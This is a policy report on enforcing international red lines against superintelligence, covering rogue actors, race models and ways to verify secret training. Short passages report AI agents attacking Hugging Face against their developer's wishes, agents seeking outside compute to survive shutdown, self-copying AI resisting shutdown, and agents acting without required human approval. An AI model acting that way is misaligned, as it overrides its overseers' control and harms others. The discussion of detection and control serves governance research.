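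Trager expects the United States and China to join, particularly if their trading partners do, but this is the least certain part of the plan. The partners have leverage because a frontier laboratory's chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory and materials from Japan and Taiwan. But the Financial Action Task Force began with American support and drew much of its power from the dollar. An AI body without the United States would have to be willing to list it as non-compliant, and several of those suppliers depend on American military protection. In the short term, such a body could probably at most establish common rules among countries that have no frontier laboratory, which the United States and China could adopt later.

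Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest market access as another source of pressure. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they recommend that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union open their combined markets only to companies whose models have passed tests and independent audits. They also want these countries to bring red lines to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. When the article was published, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call for an international AI agency.

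### National bills and the laws behind them

Whichever form an agreement took, each state would have to write the line into its own law. British legislators have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a ban. Neither proposal was law as of early December 2026.

A national ban can work with a vaguer definition than a treaty can, because a court can decide whether a company has crossed the line. But a company needs to know before a training run whether the resulting model would be illegal, and it cannot know this if the definition depends on whether the model outperforms humans. A workable ban would therefore need a regulator that could set thresholds in advance.

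An American ban would cover most of the world's leading laboratories, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it would gain only about six months unless China followed. A British ban would directly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its American parent could move the work elsewhere. The British ban might be more useful as a finished text that other parliaments could copy.

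Most countries have little such law to build on. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, looking for four kinds of provision on general-purpose AI: duties to assess severe risks, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were binding, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appeared mostly in non-binding guidance and strategy papers.

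Most of the prohibitions cover conduct, not capabilities, so the authorities usually can't act until someone misuses a system. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. Many have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings, for example by stopping the sale of a model that has crossed a red line.

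The survey is a working paper based on data from July 2026, and its count of provisions gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a major prohibition. Even so, the gap it found is too large to be explained by the counting method. The gap is also understandable, since these governments cannot license a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. They would give up little today by banning the building of superintelligence, because nobody in their territory is close to building it, and a ban would leave fewer places to move for a laboratory that wanted to avoid American or Chinese rules.

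Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps before the world agrees on which capabilities to forbid. They could, for example, define general-purpose models in binding law and let their testing bodies keep dangerous ones off the market. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers among the countries sampled. If the United States and China did agree on a threshold, countries with such laws could adopt it by adding a number to the existing text, while the others would first have to create a regulator with the power to enforce it.

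## Who stays outside and how they weaken the agreement

Even if the United States and China agreed on a red line, others could still cross it, and so could the two governments themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "rogue actors" for terrorist groups and small pariah states, and treats rival states and uncontrolled AI as separate threats. That definition helps governments decide whom to keep chips from, but it is too narrow for a red-line agreement. A respected government or company that crosses the line in secret can do more damage than a terrorist group. AI agents should also count as rogue actors, because they can cross the line even when everyone in charge of them meant to keep it.

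Anyone who wants a forbidden model needs either the chips and skilled people to train it or a copy of someone else's weights. Rogue actors differ mainly in which of these they lack. The lags below are based on estimates by Epoch AI, Scher and colleagues, and Finke.

| Rogue actor | What it lacks | Lag behind the frontier | Lines it gets past most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party that cheats in secret | Only a place to hide the work | None | Limits on research, waiting periods |
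| State that refuses to join | Chips | 4 to 14 months for China, a couple of years for the next developer | All of them, since none binds it |
| Company or research group that breaks away | Chips and a country that will have it | The 4 to 12 months it takes to build a data centre | National bans |
| Criminal or terrorist | Weights, and often practical skill | About 4 months with open weights, none with stolen ones | Bans on use or release |
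| AI agent without authority | Computers and weights that it controls | None, if it runs on a laboratory's newest model | Human approval |

### Parties that cheat

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then broke it on an industrial scale. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), the Politburo set up an organisation in 1973 and 1974, later known as Biopreparat, to develop and produce biological weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. It grew to 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* recounts that the Soviet programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA began before the Asilomar conference.

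The convention did not allow inspections, and *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* attributes its poor record to this weakness. Western governments had also closed the intelligence desks that might have noticed the Soviet programme. In 1979, despite a release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Western experts convinced their governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed since the convention began.

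A party that cheats has no lag, because it already has chips, staff and model weights when it signs. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and may keep inspectors out of military data centres.

Some red lines are easier to cheat on than others. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans work based on its purpose, but the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Limits on AI research have a similar weakness, because a dishonest laboratory could pass off forbidden work as safety research. A cap on training compute is harder to evade this way because it applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose. But a secret AI project would probably need far fewer people than Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, so fewer people could defect and expose it.

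Mistrust seems to have encouraged the Soviet cheating. The United States had abandoned its offensive programme in 1969, but Davis writes that Moscow did not believe this and regarded the convention as a "worthless piece of paper".

### States that refuse and groups that leave

A state that refuses to join the agreement is not bound by it. China's refusal would matter most, because only Chinese developers are close behind the American ones. A smaller state could still weaken the agreement by hosting companies and researchers who want to escape limits elsewhere. Barnett points out that governments could not enforce limits on research if researchers moved to a country that did not cooperate.

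*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes how the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium with centrifuges, in 1972. His employers let him visit the enrichment plant without clearance. In 1974 they asked him to translate the more advanced German designs, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium less than two and a half years later, in April 1978.

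Khan's network then began selling centrifuge technology, to Iran from about the late 1980s and later to North Korea and Libya. Iran and Libya were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Pakistan was not, so an outsider was helping members to cheat. The network shipped goods through places with weak export controls, such as Dubai and Malaysia, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. It collapsed after October 2003, when American and Italian authorities removed a cargo of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya.

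Khan's customers had very different results. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, but much of the equipment barely left its packing crates. Libya lacked the expertise and the capable institutions to use it. Iran received drawings and samples, and has since developed at least ten centrifuge models. Experts still dispute how much of that progress Iran owes to Khan.

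People who broke away from an AI company could remember its best algorithms, but they would still need chips. He Jiankui could work with standard laboratory methods, whereas a breakaway laboratory would need a large data centre to train a frontier model. Building one would take about four months even at the record pace that Finke cites, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre will take 12 months. Renting chips would be quicker, but the owner might ask what they were for.

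If the group had also copied the weights, it could skip training. Anyone who bought the weights would need much less skill than Libya did, because a working model already contains most of the expertise that went into it. Khan's customers, including Libya, had to assemble each centrifuge from about a hundred parts, while a copied model runs as well as the original.

### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals and terrorists cannot afford to train a frontier model, so they depend on weights that others publish or that they can steal. A cap on training compute therefore stops them from getting models that exceed it, even if nobody knows who they are. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

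Safeguards in open-weight models offer little protection. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its weights were due to follow within two weeks. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the weights were due. They report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, which is also true of many small organisations.

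Access to a dangerous technology does not guarantee a successful attack. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group, but the programme is not known to have harmed anyone. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with former members, which a team led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig conducted partly in Japanese prisons. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. From 1990 to 1993 its members produced hundreds of tonnes of liquid they believed contained deadly toxins or bacteria, and sprayed some of it around Tokyo. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. The sect had probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and Bleek thinks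 its other mistakes would have made the attacks fail anyway.

Aum did far more harm with chemistry. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

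AISI's study of viral recovery suggests that AI may now supply some of the knowledge Aum lacked. Terrorists would still have to do the manual work themselves, which Aum did badly. But Aum's failure is less reassuring than it was in 1995, and one eccentric sect was never much evidence of what a more competent group could do.

### AI agents without authority

A party's own AI agents can cross a red line that the party is trying to keep. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. Most of those agents ran on an unreleased research model, so they did not lag behind the frontier. To survive a shutdown, such agents would need computers outside their developer's control and either their own weights or another model's.

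AI agents cannot sign an agreement, and the threat of a fine or prison is unlikely to deter them. A rule that requires human approval fails as soon as an agent finds a way to act without it. A cap on training compute is easier to enforce, at least on monitored chips, because inspectors can count the operations whether a person or an agent started the training run.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each of n actors has a probability p of crossing the line in a given year, and that they decide independently. The probability that nobody crosses is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is

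1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each capable actor independently has a 1% chance of crossing a red line, the chance that at least one crosses is 5% with five actors and 39% with fifty. If the 1% chance recurs every year, five actors also reach 39% after ten years. A halt that lasts for decades therefore needs either very few capable actors or a very low chance that each one crosses. The number of capable actors also grows as algorithms improve and training needs less compute.

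Who stays outside the agreement can matter more than how many do, because some actors are more likely to cross a red line than others. If four outsiders each have a 1% chance of crossing and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one crosses is 23%, assuming they act independently. Persuading the fifth not to cross would cut this to 4%, while persuading one of the other four would only cut it to 22%.

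Laboratories don't decide independently either. They read the same papers and respond to the same news, so they may all judge the danger correctly or all misjudge it. This usually makes it less likely that at least one crosses a red line, but more likely that several cross together. One crossing can also provoke others, which the formula leaves out.

### The unilateralist's curse

People can cross a line with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N people who care only about the common good and can each take some step on their own, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Nobody knows the step's true value V, so each person estimates it, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it is positive, and the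 probability that somebody goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For example, suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of misjudging the step. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. In effect, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He thought that a few "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

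Someone who understands the problem can correct for it. Acting alone makes a difference only if everyone else has decided not to act, and their decisions are evidence that the lone optimist is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each person should be if true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. In their model, a majority vote does almost as well as perfect knowledge.

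Obeying national law would not solve the problem for AI. If every laboratory deferred to its own government, the most optimistic government would decide for the world, and laboratories that wanted to go ahead could move there. The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block a good decision. For example, each of 44 states can prevent the nuclear test-ban treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

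The model's assumptions fit AI only partly. Laboratories also want profits, which makes them more likely to go ahead than the model implies. Their errors are not independent, as the model assumes they are. The model also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it, but the head of a laboratory may sincerely believe that it would build superintelligence more safely than its rivals. That belief creates another curse, because the laboratory that most overrates its own safety will be the most eager to go first.

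Critics object that unilateral action has often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, for example, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their contemporaries started much of what we now call progress, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses their concession to argue against them. The objection is strongest where others can undo a mistake, and much weaker for a dangerous model whose weights nobody can recall. An employee who exposes a secret breach of the agreement also acts unilaterally, but helps to uphold it.

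### Why more competitors mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

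Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

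If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity make everyone less careful. The table gives the probability of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2, which means that differences in capability can outweigh differences in safety.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
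| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

An outsider that joins the race can therefore increase the danger without winning, because the others take fewer precautions to stay ahead of it. Less hostility between teams reduces the danger. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving hostility (e) would reduce the risk from 60% to 20%.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

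In the model, teams cut more corners when they know they are almost level, so opening laboratories to evaluators who reveal how close the competitors are might intensify the race. But the model does not include an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build and that an agreement could move the teams away from the outcome they would reach by competing. Ideally, a laboratory would learn that its rivals were respecting the red line without learning how advanced their work was, but evaluators might struggle to report compliance without hinting at progress.

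The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, equally hostile rivals, and a danger that depends only on the winner's precautions. In reality, laboratories release many AI models and can learn from small accidents. The AI agents in 2026 also came from a laboratory that had not yet won the race, so losers can cause harm too.

### What outsiders build and what they excuse

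An outsider can damage the agreement through what it builds or by giving the parties an excuse to defect, and it can do one without the other. A terrorist with an open-weight model might kill people but would give Google little reason to train a larger model. A state that refuses to join and is seven months behind cannot surpass the best existing models for some time, but from the first day the parties can cite it as a reason to continue development.

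Companies have already written clauses into their policies that excuse them from restraint if rivals do not hold back. A single visible outsider could therefore lead several cautious parties to become rogue actors.

When a party cheats in secret, the others keep holding back, and all the damage comes from what the cheater builds until somebody suspects it. But suspicion can do harm even when it is wrong, as Moscow's doubts about American disarmament suggest. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the AI race by saying it would happen without him. If every competitor reasons this way, each one's participation gives the others more reason to believe it.

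### Whether China would carry on

The most common excuse in Washington is that if America stops, China will not. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May 2026.

Other comparisons show a smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the difference between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%. In July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

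That headline goes too far, because a laboratory can be level at everyday work and well behind in the abilities that a red line would cover. When AISI and CAISI tested K3's ability to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies on both sides have not released.

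China also has fewer chips. Going by the Korea Times' figures, the United States has about five times as much computing power. Chinese companies have still kept up fairly well, partly by concentrating on cheaper open models (DW, 2026). Because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, criminals and other states quickly gain access to their progress.

Catching up is probably easier than leading. A follower can read the leader's papers and distil its models, but it would lose that help once it caught up with a leader that had stopped. The seven-month lag indicates roughly when Chinese laboratories would match today's American models, not how quickly they would move beyond them. Scher and colleagues admit that how long anyone would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence is unclear.

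The argument therefore holds against a long halt by the United States alone, which China would probably undo within a year. It is weak against a short delay. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would set developers back about two months, which is less than the smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded. The argument does not apply to a halt that China joins, because the remaining developers would be a couple of years behind and developers of open-weight models would have no new frontier advances to follow.

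A joint halt would still have to cover several laboratories in each country. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes "a number of organizations" near the frontier on both sides but does not count them. The obvious American candidates are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The Chinese candidates include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), whose GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, according to CAISI. Ten is a reasonable working figure. If each laboratory had an independent 1% chance of crossing the line in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. At 5% each, it would be about 40%.

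### Which kinds of spread are permanent

The parties would have a chance to recover from some failures. Some developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and Barnett sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms and new approaches to AI; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running |
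| Difficult | Chips in places that nobody tracks; new chip makers; training across scattered clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; power spread among more states |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another model that could, or do either after being modified. The classification is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the reasons for it are mostly convincing. A government that refuses inspectors can change its mind after an election or a scare, but nobody can undo the spread of a better algorithm.

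On this view, the harm a state does by refusing to join is reversible until it trains such a model. After that, persuading it to join no longer solves the problem. It could promise to delete the model, but it could not prove that it had, so even an honest state would remain under suspicion. Developers train a frontier model on many chips, each holding part or all of the weights, and save numerous intermediate versions. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and a developer could make a hidden copy more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett therefore considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

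A red line on training is easier to enforce than one on running a model because training requires far more hardware in one place. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Inspectors trying to prevent training can concentrate on large data centres, but to stop people from running a dangerous model, they would have to monitor every small cluster that could hold it and tell forbidden work apart from ordinary use. If the model could do AI research, whoever ran it could also develop better algorithms without a large training run.

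This advantage will shrink as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, or if models come to need large data centres to run.

A dangerous model also becomes harder to contain as more people get its weights. If a developer shared the model with a few partners, the authorities might still stop it from spreading, although they could not be sure that no other copies existed. They would have little hope of containing it after thousands of people had downloaded it. An AI system that could obtain its own computing power, copy itself and resist being shut down would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the internet worldwide or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

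## Detecting secret work past the line

Because a trained model is hard to contain, inspectors would look mainly for training runs and the research behind them. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need scarce chips, a great deal of electricity, a large building and people with rare skills, but small runs are much harder to detect.

### The traces of a large training run

New chips are the easiest thing to track. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks in their production, and so are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

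Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further searching would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary use, but a hidden project could have roughly a million chips at most.

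Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, but electricity use can also reveal a large site. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself draws 700 watts, and the rest goes to cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as 17 American homes.

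The table below extends this to other sites, at 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips on site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes, unless the owner hides it very well |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months | Usually |
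| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 9.5 months | 79 years | No |

This kind of monitoring suits a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, because a site small enough to escape notice would need years to reach it, but not a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in a month. As algorithms improve, dangerous training runs will need less compute and fit into smaller sites.

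The boundary at about 10 megawatts rests on little data. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one would be difficult. Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night, so they can be mistaken for data centres.

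Private researchers already do some of this monitoring. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, shows that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which would usually give inspectors months to notice one. But public sources miss a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of more than 500 machines captured only 10 to 20% of the total.

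### Checking what declared chips are doing

Verification would begin with every owner of a large cluster declaring where its chips are and what they are used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that American, European and Chinese rules already require some self-reporting, but that this does not replace outside checks.

The simplest outside check is for inspectors to visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if states granted access. Inspectors would know where the chips are, but they could not tell from a count whether the chips were being used for a forbidden training run or to run a chatbot for customers.

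*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that could together establish what known AI chips are used for and whether there are hidden ones.

| Layer | What it can show | What it can miss | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip ran | Activity on chips whose security someone has broken | About 5 to 8 years |
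| Devices that tap the traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Encrypted traffic and work inside a single chip | Perhaps 2 years for one design, longer for the strongest |
| Sensors for power and heat | Whether the chips did much more work than declared | Small discrepancies | After more research, but on existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | A breach by a few loyal people | Now |
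| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Good liars | Now |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, even without the other state's cooperation | Well-guarded projects; other states may also doubt the evidence | Now |

The sensors would support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. A laboratory declares each job, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on chips they trust. They then use the sensors to check whether the declared jobs add up to the work the laboratory's chips did. If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 random repeats have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A laboratory might still forge records that pass such a test, and researchers are still working out how to prevent this.

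The sensors' margin of error matters most when the limit is low. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. An error of 5% would leave 360,000 of those hours unaccounted for, enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 0.5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit but half of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

Security features inside the chips would be more exact, but they are the furthest from ready. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the system would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. Waiting for old chips to wear out would be slow,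 and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

External devices could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a verified agreement between the United States and China, the initial hardware costs less than $10 billion, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also argues that rules on data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. The technology was still uneven in November 2026, when *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) called for further research and testing. Their team includes Chinese and Western researchers, which matters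 because neither government is likely to accept devices that only the other side has designed.

### Searching for hidden sites

Perfect checks on declared chips achieve little if a state can keep a second data centre secret. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. If inspectors would catch 95% of breaches on declared chips but only 30% of those at hidden sites, their chance of catching a well-informed cheat is about 30%.

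The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If each matched an H100, together they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days, but a single site housing them all would need some 390 megawatts and would be hard to hide. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project acknowledges that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

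Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden site. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, without counting the people who built and supplied the data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards modelled on an American programme for financial whistleblowers, which offers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for an informant's family could also help. But people can keep quiet for a long time. The defector who convinced the West that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme came forward about 15 years after it began. A laboratory that automates its research will also employ fewer people who could talk.

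Inspectors who receive a tip need the right to follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state may not refuse. No member has used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work against a state that is hiding a violation.

### How scientists caught the makers of CFC-11

Outsiders detected a secret breach of the Montreal Protocol. Its parties agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, and reported almost none afterwards. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists could estimate how quickly the amount in the air should fall. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter,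 and the most likely explanation was undeclared new production.

Air measurements also gave clues to the source. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, and at an observatory in Hawaii the gas arrived with other pollutants from eastern Asia. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 in foam. A team led by Matthew Rigby then combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and in 2019 attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

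Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012. The scientists did not need China's permission or data to discover the breach, and the campaigners used interviews to identify companies that could not be identified from air measurements.

Secret AI work would be harder to detect than CFC-11 emissions. Winds carry CFC-11 to anyone with a measuring station, but the heat from a data centre stays near the building, so inspectors have to look in the right place. Detection would also have to be faster. Montzka's report came more than five years after emissions rose, which delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it. In five years, a hidden laboratory could train many models, and nobody could recall them once they had spread. The Chinese government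 also had little reason to protect a few foam makers, whereas a state running a secret AI project would protect it.

The closest substitute for air measurements may be to test the models that a state or company releases and look for gains in ability that its declared work cannot explain. Scher includes this testing among the mechanisms for checking research, but it fails when a secret project does not release its models. Even with access to the models, evaluators can only raise a suspicion, because nobody can predict precisely how much better a model should be for a given amount of compute.

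### Checking research itself

A ban on certain research is harder to verify than a cap on training. Scher reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would therefore have to watch people and organisations as well as chips. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for this, though five prevent violations instead of detecting them.

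| Target | Mechanisms | What they can show | Limits and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' orders to comply; lie detectors; sting operations | That a project exists and who is involved | May miss small, loyal teams. Most have precedents and could start early; lie detectors are unreliable |
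| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring of work computers; checks on chip-design software; checks on chip factories; signed statements by staff; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains; secure workplaces | Whether known laboratories are doing forbidden work | Miss work done elsewhere. Signed statements are easy to introduce; trustworthy AI review needs development |
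| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; detection of forbidden experiments; limits on which models may run | Whether monitored chips are helping forbidden research | Miss every unmonitored chip. Most need considerable development |
| Spread of tools and knowledge (3) | Preventing AI that can do the research; keeping such AI from spreading; securing algorithms and data | Nothing directly, but they make secret research harder | Some security measures could start now; a determined state might still steal the models |

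Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most useful mechanisms against secret projects, and automated reviews are probably the most useful at declared laboratories. Resident auditors have a long record in nuclear power. The American regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit similar evaluators.

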